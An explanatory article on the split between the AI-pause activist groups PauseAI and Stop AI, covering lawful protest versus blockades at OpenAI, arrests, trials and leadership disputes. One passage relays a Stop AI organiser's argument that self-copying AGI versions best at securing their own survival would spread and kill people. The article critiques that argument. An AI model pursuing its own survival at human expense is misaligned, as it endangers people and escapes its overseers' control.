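# The split between PauseAI and Stop AI over civil disobedience and arrests

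## How PauseAI and Stop AI became separate groups

PauseAI and Stop AI are two activist groups that want governments to halt the development of the most advanced artificial intelligence. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, holds demonstrations, lobbies politicians and forbids its volunteers to break the law. Stop AI began in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2024, after its founders fell out with the leader of PauseAI's American counterpart over tactics. Its members have blocked the doors of the AI company OpenAI and gone to jail for it.

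Both groups fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. Several companies are openly trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system as capable as a person at most mental work, and the activists expect superintelligence to follow. People might be unable to stop a superintelligent system if its goals conflicted with human survival. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic shared this concern in May 2023, when they ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as Morgan (2026) recounts in *Inside the AI resistance*, a magazine profile of Stop AI's people.

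Civil disobedience means openly and nonviolently breaking a law to press for a change in law or policy, usually while accepting the penalty. In this dispute it mainly takes the form of blockades, in which protesters physically obstruct an entrance or a road. Hunger strikes on public pavements and marches normally break no law, so they don't count as civil disobedience.

Incrementalists are a third party to the argument. They take the dangers of AI seriously but work for gradual safeguards through companies, research, funders or governments rather than campaigning for an immediate halt. This was the traditional approach in AI safety. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls it the "inside game" and credits it with achievements including the transparency rules in the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI and the British institute that tests new models.

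### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, he had put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the risk from AI. The name came from an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, had published two months earlier to ask AI companies for a pause. More than 1,000 technology leaders and experts, including Elon Musk, signed it, and by early 2024 PauseAI reported more than 33,000 signatures. Goldman (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the institute has since become PauseAI's largest single funder.

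PauseAI held its first protest in May 2023, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. That November it demonstrated at the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England. In May 2024 it held protests in thirteen countries before the next summit, in Seoul.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI, a nonprofit with its own tax-exempt status. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and used to work on wild animal welfare at a think tank, founded it and runs it. The two organisations share a name and a central demand, but they have become more separate over time. In late 2025 PauseAI still listed Elmore in its own leadership team. A later version of the same page lists Maxime Fournes as chief executive and Elmore only among the heads of national chapters. In 2026 da Rui and Fournes wrote in *Existential AI safety needs an effective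 social movement. PauseAI is building it* that their case for funding PauseAI did not concern PauseAI US, which had different leaders and a different approach.

By early September PauseAI had gone further and withdrawn its endorsement of the leadership of PauseAI US. Its statement objected to public attacks on people's character, which it considers incompatible with nonviolence. Readers of the forum LessWrong argued over the statement under the heading *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* (2026). Several commenters found the reasoning absurd, and some defended Elmore's harshness as proportionate to the danger. The dispute was not about law-breaking. PauseAI's code of conduct requires volunteers to obey the law, and PauseAI US has its volunteers sign an agreement to do so.

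In PauseAI's first year, its members had not settled how disruptive they wanted to be. WIRED reported on that disagreement in May 2024, around the time of the thirteen-country protest. Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* reproduced the article's opening scene, in which about 20 people rehearsed a chant outside a government department in London. They called for safe AI, but hesitated when asked when they wanted it, and someone suggested "Later?" After conferring, they decided to demand an immediate pause instead. They were debating wording rather than whether to chain doors, but the scene gives some idea of how mild the protests were when two people on the edge of the movement wanted something much more forceful.

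### From No AGI to Stop AI

One of the two was Sam Kirchner, then in his mid-twenties. Before Stop AI existed, he ran social media accounts and organised protests under the name "No AGI". It is unclear how much of a group this was. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes it as an informal hashtag, while VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* introduces Kirchner as the head of a political group.

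No AGI and PauseAI US held a joint protest at OpenAI's San Francisco office on 12 February 2024. OpenAI had just deleted a ban on military uses from its usage policy, and a week later it emerged that the company was taking on the Pentagon as a client. PauseAI's announcement (2024) listed Elmore and Kirchner as the contacts. Dozens of people came, and both organisers expected to hold another joint protest. PauseAI US has since said that it did most of the organising and that its own rules on lawful conduct applied.

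Guido Reichstadter, the other founder, was about twenty years older and had a long record of civil disobedience. In 2022 he spent two weeks on hunger strike over climate change outside a mayor's office in Miami, and then 28 hours on top of a bridge in Washington to protest the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He also appears in an undated list of PauseAI teams as head of the Mass Mobilization Team, which helped people set up local groups.

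Accounts of how the two men left differ slightly. Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out" because they were pushing for protests that would break the law. PauseAI US gave a longer account in a November 2025 statement that circulated with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* (2025). According to the statement, PauseAI's leaders refused to let Kirchner and Reichstadter carry out illegal actions such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors, so the two founded Stop AI.

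Reichstadter did not mention an expulsion when he gave Morgan his side. He said that he met Kirchner through PauseAI, and that they started their own group because they both believed in civil resistance and direct action, which PauseAI did not allow. Kirchner gave less of an explanation. In a 2024 Stop AI press release, he said that PauseAI might look radical to people in technology but not to the general public, and that the public would not find a complete stop to AGI radical either. If he was right about the public, PauseAI did not need to be so cautious to avoid a backlash.

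A third version of events conflicts with Elmore's account that Kirchner was expelled. In November 2025, PauseAI added a note to its old page about the February protest, saying that Kirchner had never been a member, volunteer or leader and had taken part only as the representative of No AGI. The note doesn't mention Reichstadter. The most likely way to reconcile the accounts is that Elmore stopped working with Kirchner, who had his own group, and expelled Reichstadter, who did hold a post in PauseAI. PauseAI also had a strong motive to play down its connection to Kirchner that week, because he was missing and OpenAI had just locked down its offices over an alleged threat from him.

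None of these accounts gives a date for the break. It must have happened between the joint protest in February 2024 and October 2024, when a Stop AI organiser used *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) to announce the group's first sit-in at OpenAI's gate. The number of founders is also unsettled. Most reports name two, but a July 2025 press release from Stop AI (2025) lists Derek Allen as a third.

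Neither Kirchner nor Reichstadter belongs to Stop AI today. According to Morgan, Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, but Stop AI has said it removed both men that year. Five people now lead the group jointly and have widened its message beyond extinction to include surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs.

### A pause or a permanent ban

The groups' names describe their demands fairly well. PauseAI asks for a worldwide halt to frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". The halt could last a long time, and Elmore spoke in February 2024 of an "indefinite" one, but it would end once those conditions were met. PauseAI US wants an international treaty to impose the halt. It expects to do most of its good before any treaty, by widening the range of policies that people consider reasonable so that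 moderate safety measures are easier to pass, and in this respect it is closer to the incrementalists than its slogans suggest.

Stop AI wants a permanent ban, and its written proposal calls on governments to destroy every existing general-purpose model, which it defines as anything at or above the level of GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023. That definition would now cover nearly every chatbot in wide use. Companies that exist only to build such models would have to disband. The state would track computer chips the way it tracks supplies for nuclear weapons, and a new federal agency, staffed only by people who believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible, would enforce the ban. The proposal would also outlaw AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

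To make the ban enforceable, Stop AI proposes limiting the computation used to train a model. The limit would start at 10²⁵ operations, about what it says GPT-4 took, and then drop to 10¹², a ten-trillionth of that, because better algorithms will get more ability out of less computation. Stop AI justifies the lower figure by comparison with Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but this confuses Watson's speed, in operations per second, with the total number of operations used in training. A machine as fast as Watson would reach the lower limit in a fraction of a second. Read literally, that limit would forbid almost any useful neural network, which is hard to reconcile with the proposal's promise to leave room for specialised tools.

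Stop AI wants a permanent stop because it believes nobody could ever show that PauseAI's condition had been met. The organiser who wrote the October 2024 post argues that no AGI exists to test in advance, that nobody can model mathematically how a machine that rewrites itself will affect the world over the long run, and that complex machinery eventually fails in unforeseen ways. The organiser also argues that an AGI's hardware and code would keep varying and copying themselves, so the versions best at securing their own survival would spread. The conditions that suit those versions, such as extreme temperatures or toxic chemicals, would then kill people. From this the organiser concludes that the long-run chance of extinction exceeds 99%.

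The first steps support much less than that. The lack of a proof of safety is a reason for caution, but it does not make catastrophe likely. The figure depends almost entirely on the last step, the claim that artificial components would evolve towards conditions lethal to humans and that no control system could prevent it. One commenter on the post objected that even among people who worry about AI, only a fringe minority gives a number like 99%. The organiser disagreed with the short timetable in Stop AI's press release, and wrote that AGI within a year "makes no sense".

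Kirchner also objected to AGI because he thought it would take away the work that gives people meaning, which he called the "psychological threat". He told VentureBeat this in February 2024, and said researchers should look at emulating the human brain instead. He would have objected even to a perfectly safe AGI, whereas PauseAI could in principle accept one.

The aims differed from the beginning, but that difference did not necessarily cause the split. Elmore and Kirchner each stated their aim to the same reporter at a protest they had organised together, and PauseAI's announcement of that protest included Kirchner's argument about meaning under his name. The difference also matters less in the short run than the wording suggests, because a group that wants a halt until somebody proves safety and a group that thinks such a proof is impossible would both want to stop training the next large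 model. Elmore, PauseAI US and Reichstadter all attribute the split to law-breaking, though the difference in aims probably made it easier to separate permanently.

### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter calling for a pause.
- May 2023: Meindertsma founds PauseAI, which holds its first protest in Brussels.
- 12 February 2024: PauseAI US and No AGI protest together at OpenAI.
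- 13 May 2024: PauseAI supporters demonstrate in thirteen countries.
- 21 October 2024: The date Stop AI announces for its first sit-in at OpenAI's gate.
- February 2025: Police arrest three Stop AI protesters, Reichstadter among them, for blocking OpenAI's doors.
- September 2025: Reichstadter, by now outside Stop AI, spends 30 days on hunger strike at Anthropic's headquarters.
- November 2025: An investigator for the public defender serves OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena on stage.
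- 21 November 2025: OpenAI locks down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from Kirchner, whom Stop AI has expelled; he misses a court hearing the same day, and a judge issues a warrant, according to Techdirt.
- December 2025: Reichstadter goes to jail for allegedly defying a stay-away order, a judge's order barring him from OpenAI's premises.
- 10 April 2026: An attacker tries to firebomb Altman's home; both groups condemn it and say the suspect was never a member.
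- June 2026: A jury returns the first verdict in the blockade prosecutions.
- August 2026: ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) ("The first in the world") reports a 14-day jail sentence for Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old Stop AI organiser.
- Early September 2026: PauseAI's break with the leadership of PauseAI US is public.
- 23 November 2026: Elliot Callender, aged 22, begins a hunger strike outside Anthropic, still under way when Pho (2026) described it in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* on 2 December.

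## PauseAI's case for protest within the law

PauseAI's case for staying within the law starts from its goal of a treaty, which only governments can sign. In their appeal for funding, da Rui and Fournes argue that politicians who accept the danger do nothing because no voters are pressing them to act. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on AI, more or less believes it, and then goes back to the subjects her constituents write to her about. They say they saw this at PauseAI's Brussels conference in February 2026, where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support.

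On this view, a protest mainly shows politicians how many people care. The two writers borrow a formula from Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, who held that political leaders respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Volunteers' letters needn't be well written, because a politician's staff weigh how many arrive and how much effort the senders made. A march also shows numbers and commitment. By Tilly's measures, a blockade shows more commitment than letter-writing because participants accept jail, but few people will do that, so the numbers stay small. Onlookers will also disagree about whether blocking a door makes the protesters more or less worthy.

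The two also worry that people will take PauseAI for rebels. They use a scheme by the movement strategist Bill Moyer, in which a lasting movement needs citizens who make concern look normal, reformers who work inside institutions, rebels who force the subject onto the agenda through defiance, and "change agents" who organise the public. PauseAI casts itself as a change agent. If it looked like a rebel, they argue, it would "forfeit its own credibility" and make it harder for ordinary people to voice concern. They add that parts of the industry already portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants. This argument is about image rather than law, but getting arrested is one of the surest ways to look like a rebel.

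Many members of PauseAI's British chapter had never taken part in grassroots advocacy before, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the chapter's 2026 review of its own work. The chapter counts this as a strength, and it keeps its tone measured and its imagery positive to appeal to a "silent majority who are not very politically active". The review connects this approach with nonviolence and doesn't mention arrests, but the argument easily extends to them, because someone who has never been on a march is unlikely to start with one that could get them arrested.

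Elmore's reasons are partly about control. She told Goldman that her side vets volunteers and tightly controls its messages so that nobody associates it with extreme views. PauseAI expresses a similar concern in its list of values, where it writes that people often dismiss its worries as crazy and that it must therefore be "extra careful to not look crazy".

Elmore also gave the most principled version of the case. She described an April 2026 demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress as "democratic change through democratic means". She was contrasting this work with the firebombing of Altman's home that week, not with Stop AI's sit-ins. Defenders of civil disobedience usually see it as part of democratic politics, so she would need another argument to rule out a nonviolent sit-in.

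PauseAI's guide to organising protests also says that protests often shift public opinion, voting and company behaviour, that most people support peaceful ones, and that there is no evidence of a backlash "unless the protest is violent". If this is right, it is a good reason to march, but not to avoid blockades, which aren't violent. The rule against law-breaking therefore has to depend on the arguments about credibility and recruits.

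### The rule in practice

Everyone who takes part in a PauseAI protest commits to an eight-point code. Protesters agree to avoid physical and verbal aggression, to treat police and bystanders with respect, and to take responsibility for complying with "all applicable local, regional, and national laws". They also agree to follow police instructions unless these conflict with their own rights or safety, and to report anyone who breaks the code. Under the last point, "Action over doom", they agree to talk about solutions.

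The code covers PauseAI's own protests. It has no rule on whether volunteers may join another group's blockade, although it includes a request that protesters avoid anything that might undermine the movement's reputation. Because the code defers to local law, volunteers face much stricter limits in countries that restrict demonstrations.

Joining PauseAI is easy. A newcomer signs up on the website or on Discord, the chat service where PauseAI does most of its coordination. According to PauseAI's description of the organisation, someone from the onboarding team then invites the newcomer to a one-to-one call and suggests a local group or a team. PauseAI also has a volunteer agreement, which it reminds applicants to its software team to sign. This process resembles an induction more than a background check, and people can post on the public Discord server without going through it.

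Responses to misconduct under PauseAI's general code range from an informal reminder through formal warnings and suspension to a permanent ban, with referral to the authorities where appropriate. The harshest known penalty for wanting to break the law is still Elmore's expulsion of Stop AI's founders. In April 2026, it emerged that the suspect in the attack on Altman's home had been on PauseAI's Discord server for about two years. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he had posted 34 messages, and moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. They banned him after the attack. He had never held a role or come to an event, so most of PauseAI's checks had never applied to him.

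Much of the guide's advice on running a protest concerns publicity. Organisers should pick a place that suits the message, such as a company's headquarters or a parliament, and settle on a clear demand. They should announce the protest on social media about two weeks ahead and again the day before, and send journalists a press release 24 to 48 hours in advance. Signs should have large letters and no swear words, which the media often won't publish. On the day, the guide recommends starting with chants or "ridiculous dances" to raise the energy, followed by speeches, conversations with passers-by, and drinks afterwards. It also suggests cropping photographs tightly to make the crowd look fuller. Protesters may well be angry, but the guide advises them not to direct their anger at people nearby, because "We need to be the good guys here."

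PauseAI's guide for local groups also includes a sample plan for lobbying an American representative and two senators. The plan sets targets of ten newspaper articles or letters to the editor, 50 phone calls and 50 letters from constituents, followed by meetings with the politicians' offices. But one letter from a volunteer in Tasmania was enough to get the offer of a meeting with an MP, according to a comment under *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*.

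The movement also trains people for these meetings at conferences called PauseCon. One participant's account, *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* (2026), describes a programme of sign-making, talks by local organisers, lobbying training, meetings and a protest. Some organisers had contacted their representatives repeatedly, and others planned to do the same. The participant found PauseAI's strategy more reasonable than expected.

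### The campaign against Google DeepMind

PauseAI's 2025 campaign against Google DeepMind is probably the best example of what these methods can achieve. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of promises about testing powerful models and being open about the results. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* acknowledges that the promises were voluntary. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most advanced model, without a report on outside testing. A month later, under pressure, it published a document that PauseAI called "barebones".

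PauseAI's aim was therefore much narrower than a pause. It wanted Google to keep a promise it had already made, and in particular to say who had tested the model. In June 2025 protesters gathered outside Google's offices in King's Cross, London, and held a mock trial of the company. Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* quoted a man who expected AI to kill "you and your kids" and had flown in from Philadelphia for the protest.

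PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) describes the protest as the group's biggest yet, though the British chapter's previous largest had drawn fewer than 50 people. The PauseAI event page listed 100 sign-ups, but attendance may have differed. PauseAI held its first PauseCon in London that month, and the around 60 volunteers who came from around the world may have made up a good part of the crowd.

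The campaign had more effect in Parliament. According to *60 U.K. lawmakers accuse Google of breaking AI safety pledge*, PauseAI UK wrote an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and its members emailed their MPs to ask for signatures. The letter came out on 29 August 2025. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, counted 60 lawmakers among the signatories, and PauseAI UK later counted 63. They came from several parties and included Des Browne, a former defence secretary. In PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), they expressed "profound concern" about the company's failure to honour the commitments.

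TIME broke the story and established that Google had not given the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests new models, access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, though this did not slow AI development. *One year of PauseAI UK* notes the timing without quite claiming credit. The campaign may well have helped, but the press coverage also put pressure on Google, and Google could have restored access for its own reasons.

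In December 2025, several of the signatories spoke in a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, a secondary debating chamber of the House of Commons. PauseAI UK had proposed the debate, sent every MP a memo and drafted some of the speeches. None of this has produced a law. In November 2025, when PauseAI published *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, the government's promised AI bill was delayed and looked unlikely to take effect before 2027.

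The letter is still decent evidence for the argument about credibility. Sixty-odd politicians signed a protest group's letter two months after the group had demonstrated outside the company it targeted. Some of them would probably have hesitated if the organisers had been awaiting trial for blocking the company's doors, though nobody has tested this.

### What the two organisations said about the blockades

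Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US appears to have commented publicly on Stop AI's blockades when they happened. The clearest comment came in November 2025, after the alleged threat against OpenAI's staff, when PauseAI US said that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded", as Transformer reported. PauseAI's newsletter that month mentioned in one line, without praise or criticism, that Altman had received a subpoena on stage in connection with Stop AI's trial.

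The two organisations had the same rule for their own volunteers, but PauseAI's leaders have since been a little warmer towards radicals in general. When describing PauseAI's place among other groups, da Rui and Fournes include "radical activists that stretch the Overton window", meaning the range of policies people consider acceptable, and write that all these groups "need each other to be effective". This is the closest anyone in charge of either organisation has come to defending civil disobedience by others, though it is still not very close. Da Rui and Fournes also refuse to ally with anyone whose tactics would undermine PauseAI's longer-term aims, and they don't name Stop AI in either passage.

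PauseAI US expects its demand for a pause to help more moderate measures pass, which makes it harder to explain why it would not want groups more radical than itself. Scholars call this a radical flank effect, in which the more extreme part of a movement raises or lowers support for the moderate part. If demanding a pause makes a testing requirement look moderate, then people who chain themselves to doors might make PauseAI US look moderate. Elmore could reply that radicals can also reduce support for moderates, and that the public may not distinguish between the groups. Which of these happens is an empirical question that PauseAI US's theory of its own usefulness does not settle.

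### Whether lawful protest is too mild

PauseAI says that AI could kill everyone, perhaps soon, and asks its supporters to write letters and make signs. To some people, it looks as if PauseAI doesn't believe its own message. In the September 2026 argument on LessWrong, one commenter wrote that people who really feel their lives are in danger do more than call for a halt or a public debate, so people who hear such a mild request will conclude that the speaker isn't afraid. Another thought that a movement can be so well behaved that people ignore it, and suggested boycotts and lawsuits against AI companies. Both tactics are lawful, so a campaign could become much more combative without anyone going to jail.

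PauseAI's leaders reply that an emergency calls for preparation. In their view, a pause needs a visible public mandate, agreement among experts and other elites, political will in several major powers, a workable technical plan, and the capacity to exploit a sudden event. They see PauseAI's work as supplying the mandate, much of the political will, and the capacity to exploit such an event. On this last point they draw on the writers Mark and Paul Engler, who describe "moments of the whirlwind", when a shock brings far more people into a movement and briefly makes goals that seemed impossible achievable. On this account, only a movement that already exists can use such a moment, so a small group that commits its best volunteers to court cases is wasting the time before the shock.

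PauseAI UK very roughly estimates that its protests have doubled in size about every seven months. The march it co-organised through King's Cross in February 2026 drew around 300 people, half of them from Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. In the chapter's scenario, a march of a million people obliges the prime minister to open negotiations. Doubling every seven months, marches would take almost seven years to grow from 300 people to a million, reaching that size around the end of 2032, but PauseAI warns potential recruits that human-level AI may be only a few years away. The scenario deals with this by including a serious but survivable AI catastrophe that suddenly frightens millions of people, which could happen but is a lot to rely on.

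A second reply, which PauseAI made after the attack on Altman's home, is that the alternative to organised, peaceful movements is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. This is a reasonable argument for having a movement, but it doesn't favour PauseAI over Stop AI. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman much the same thing that week, saying that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

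### The 2026 break with PauseAI US

PauseAI and PauseAI US agreed about obeying the law but fell out over how to talk about people. Elmore had publicly condemned the heads of AI companies, their safety researchers, and people in AI safety who stay on good terms with them. In one blog post she imagined AI developers on trial after a disaster, pleading that they had broken no law, and noted that defendants at the Nuremberg trials had made the same plea. One man working on AI safety complained that she had compared him to a defender of slavery over a post he says was a joke. Another commenter thought her reading of the post was the most natural one.

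After the attacks on Altman's home, PauseAI published *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, which presents an open and courteous community as part of how to achieve a pause. Its protest code counts verbal aggression as a breach of nonviolence, and its code for all PauseAI spaces includes the rule "Critique ideas, not people".

PauseAI's chief executive made the break formal in an email to supporters, which people were arguing about online by about 4 September 2026. The chief executive wrote, "PauseAI officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership." The email endorsed pointing out harmful actions but condemned attacks on character as "not aligned with our fundamental commitment to nonviolence", either in principle or in their results. The objection was also tactical, because PauseAI believed that people in AI safety were starting to change their minds about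 a pause and wanted to make it easy for them to do so. PauseAI said it looked forward to working with volunteers in the United States, but it had no power to replace Elmore.

Elmore had rejected this reasoning well before the email. She wrote on X that working for AI companies and defending them are both wrong, and that this is "not something we can be nice about and discuss over tea". She thought there was no right way to deliver the criticism, since the people concerned don't want to hear it. According to one critic's summary of a longer post, she also argued that polite criticism is too easy to ignore in an emergency, that an angry confrontation can be the first step towards changing someone's mind, and that calling people out brings in donations and recruits. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she told effective altruists, whose movement supplies many of AI safety's staff and donors,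 that trying to convince them was no longer worth her time. Her defence of harsh speech, like the complaint that lawful protest is too mild, appeals to urgency, but she does not extend it to breaking the law.

Most of the criticism of PauseAI's statement was about the word "nonviolence". The commenters who called the reasoning absurd argued that people need to judge who is trustworthy, and that harmful actions are good evidence. Some suspected that PauseAI was trying to reassure funders. Others worried that a group unwilling to blame anyone would look naive after a disaster. One suggested a more workable rule, that organisations stick to what they can verify, such as a company's broken promise, and leave judgements of character to individuals. PauseAI's campaign against Google DeepMind would easily comply with this rule.

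The decision had more support than PauseAI's reasons for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, wrote that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic to sever ties" and would probably change the organisation's name to do it, though he didn't endorse every reason. Outsiders do confuse the two organisations. One newcomer had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they assumed that the whole movement endorsed Elmore's approach.

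## Stop AI's case for blockades, and what it did at OpenAI

Stop AI's argument starts with AI companies' own warnings. When inviting people to a protest in January 2025, it quoted Sam Altman's remark that smarter-than-human AI could be "lights out for all of us". A month later, Kirchner stood outside OpenAI with a bullhorn and told a crowd that the company was trying to build "something that they admit could kill us all", according to *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, a report by San Francisco's public broadcaster, KQED.

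This premise has become easier to defend since then. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, it warned in its paperwork that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (reported in Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Companies list many remote risks in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warning therefore doesn't show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is, but Stop AI's argument only requires the companies to admit that the risk is real.

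Its members also think ordinary politics is too slow. Stop AI's written proposal cites 2023 polls in which 72% of Americans wanted AI development to slow down and 63% wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. It calls the American government "tyrannical" for failing to act, though it says the group would prefer friendly relations with officials. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, written by one of the group's organisers, is more cautious about the polls. It says that clicking on an answer takes little commitment, and that most Americans probably do not feel strongly yet.

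Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years, told a press conference in November 2025 that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years". If she is right, PauseAI UK's marches will not reach a million people in time. For people unsure about the date, Stop AI's proposal argues that if AGI hasn't arrived in five years, the activists will have been wrong and "that is fine", but if it arrives in one or two and nobody has stopped it, there will be no second chance. This argument ignores the harm a false alarm would do, including criminal records for the activists and less trust in the next warning.

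The proposal gives two accounts of how blockades would lead to a ban. In the first, a small group could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading the entrances to AI companies' offices and data centres. In the second, blockades and ordinary protests spread the word until 3.5% of the population is taking part, or about 12 million people in the United States. The organiser's own view falls between the two. A small group could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and draw attention to the company, but many other communities would then have to restrict the data, labour and hardware that AI depends on. This version is the most believable because it relies least on blockades.

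Arrest is supposed to show that the activists mean what they say. The organiser wrote that Kirchner and Reichstadter would let police arrest them repeatedly because "We are that serious about stopping AI development." Their example would also show worried people that they could act too. Derek Allen made the same point in February 2025, when he told onlookers as police walked him to a van that they could do "exactly what I'm doing right now". Stop AI therefore has a good answer to the complaint that people who fear extinction ought to do more than write letters. Going to jail is strong evidence that the activists are sincere, though they could still be wrong about the danger.

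In October 2024, the protesters planned to keep returning to OpenAI's gate until a court held them in custody, and finally to plead the necessity defence at trial, arguing that their crime was excused because it was needed to prevent a greater and imminent harm. The organiser based this partly on harms that OpenAI was allegedly already causing, such as disinformation and deepfakes. Kirchner later called blocking the company a "legal and moral obligation" in Stop AI's notice of a press conference. The defendants readily admitted to KQED that they had obstructed OpenAI. They wanted "a jury of normal people" to hear about the threat of extinction, which Stop AI believed no jury had done before.

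The organiser also hoped that winning in court would leave the group free to block AI companies "to our heart's content". That was optimistic, because one acquittal does not bind later courts or prevent police from clearing a doorway. But the rest of the plan could work even if a blockade delayed nobody, as long as it led to arrests and a trial that people noticed.

### What Stop AI takes from earlier movements

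Stop AI's main example is Just Stop Oil, a British climate group known for blocking roads. In its proposal, Stop AI credits the group with winning its first demand, an end to new oil and gas licences, with the support of far less than 1% of the British population. Stop AI concludes that roadblocks and barricades can still win major political demands. But the Labour government that adopted this policy had promised it in its manifesto before the July 2024 election, and it's hard to know how much the roadblocks contributed. The demand was also much smaller than Stop AI's. Britain stopped licensing new fields but let existing ones keep producing, whereas Stop AI wants governments to destroy the models that companies already have.

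The 3.5% target comes from research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth on campaigns to overthrow governments. The proposal acknowledges this and says it cites the figure only to show the power of peaceful protest, but in the next paragraph it adopts the figure as its target. It also cites Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent campaigns succeed about twice as often as violent ones. An organiser has separately pointed to the Children's March, presumably the one in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, when police jailed hundreds of young civil rights protesters.

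Stop AI has taken practical help as well as tactics from Extinction Rebellion, another climate group that began in Britain. Kaufmyn told Morgan that some of Extinction Rebellion's members were mentoring Stop AI after Kirchner's disappearance. Stop AI was trying to rebuild itself internally at the time. Extinction Rebellion tries to maintain what it calls a "regenerative culture", in which activists look after each other.

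Commenters on the October 2024 post argued about whether the comparison with climate protest works. One said climate activists can cite a wealth of scientific research, while Stop AI was presenting its own opinion as fact. Another replied that Extinction Rebellion had also gone further than the scientists and still attracted plenty of support. Both may be right, since a group that exaggerates can still recruit people but is easier for critics to dismiss.

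All these models are nonviolent, and Stop AI promises in its proposal that it will never turn violent and will condemn anyone who does. It concedes that peaceful civil disobedience "may not work either", but says it is worth trying if everyone is going to die. The group planned to start in the United States, because the leading companies are there, and then to help people in China and Russia resist their own governments. It was still looking for contacts in those countries when it wrote the proposal.

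### The blockades from 2024 to 2026

Stop AI held its first three blockades within six weeks. According to its notice of an expected trial, protesters blocked the road outside OpenAI at 1515 3rd Street on 12 September 2024, then the entrance to another OpenAI office, at 575 Florida Street, on 24 September and 21 October. Kirchner and Reichstadter were to stand trial over all three blockades.

It is unclear how many people joined them or how long they kept the road and the entrance closed. In October, the organisers planned to start a sit-in at noon and expected police to arrest them that day. Around then, one of them agreed with a commenter that "catch and release" described how the authorities were treating the group. The same organiser believed the Florida Street gate opened directly onto the public sidewalk, which would mean the protesters weren't on private property while blocking it.

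Stop AI also held lawful protests. It invited people to hold signs outside OpenAI for two hours on 10 January 2025 and ruled out blocking a road or an entrance. Its event page records 18 attendees.

The best-documented blockade took place on Saturday 22 February 2025, at OpenAI's headquarters on 3rd Street. Stop AI had advertised a "legal protest" from 2 to 4 pm, but also said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest by sitting in front of the doors, according to Fox LA's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Stop AI probably meant that everyone else could take part without breaking the law.

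*Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji*, a report in San Francisco State University's student newspaper, Golden Gate Xpress, estimated that about 35 people came. Much of the rally was about Balaji, a former OpenAI researcher who had accused the company of breaking copyright law and who died in November 2024. The medical examiner ruled the death a suicide, which Balaji's parents dispute. Stop AI's invitation described Balaji as "recently killed". Kirchner was less definite, telling the newspaper that the death was "very suspicious", that a lot of evidence suggested it might not be a suicide, and that there should be a full investigation. The protesters chanted about whistleblowers as well as human lives, so a passer-by could easily have missed that the blockade was mainly about extinction.

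Reichstadter put a steel chain through the handles of the front door and locked it, and several people sat down in front. OpenAI called 911. Officers warned the protesters that they could face misdemeanour trespassing charges, then began arresting them one by one. After removing three of the five people at the entrance, they cut the chain with bolt cutters. The blockade probably lasted a couple of hours at most, though none of the reports gives its duration.

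Accounts differ on what police did with the people they removed. Golden Gate Xpress, Fox LA and Transformer report three arrests. KQED, whose reporter was there, wrote that police "detained several people", including Reichstadter and Kaufmyn. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury convicts woman of trespassing and interfering with business after chaining doors*, a press release about Kaufmyn's conviction, says only that police "cited" the protesters.

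These accounts are compatible, because California police often arrest someone for a minor offence and then release them with a citation, a ticket ordering them to appear in court. The three would be Allen, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn. But Kirchner's court case reportedly also involved an arrest that February, so the count of three may be slightly too low.

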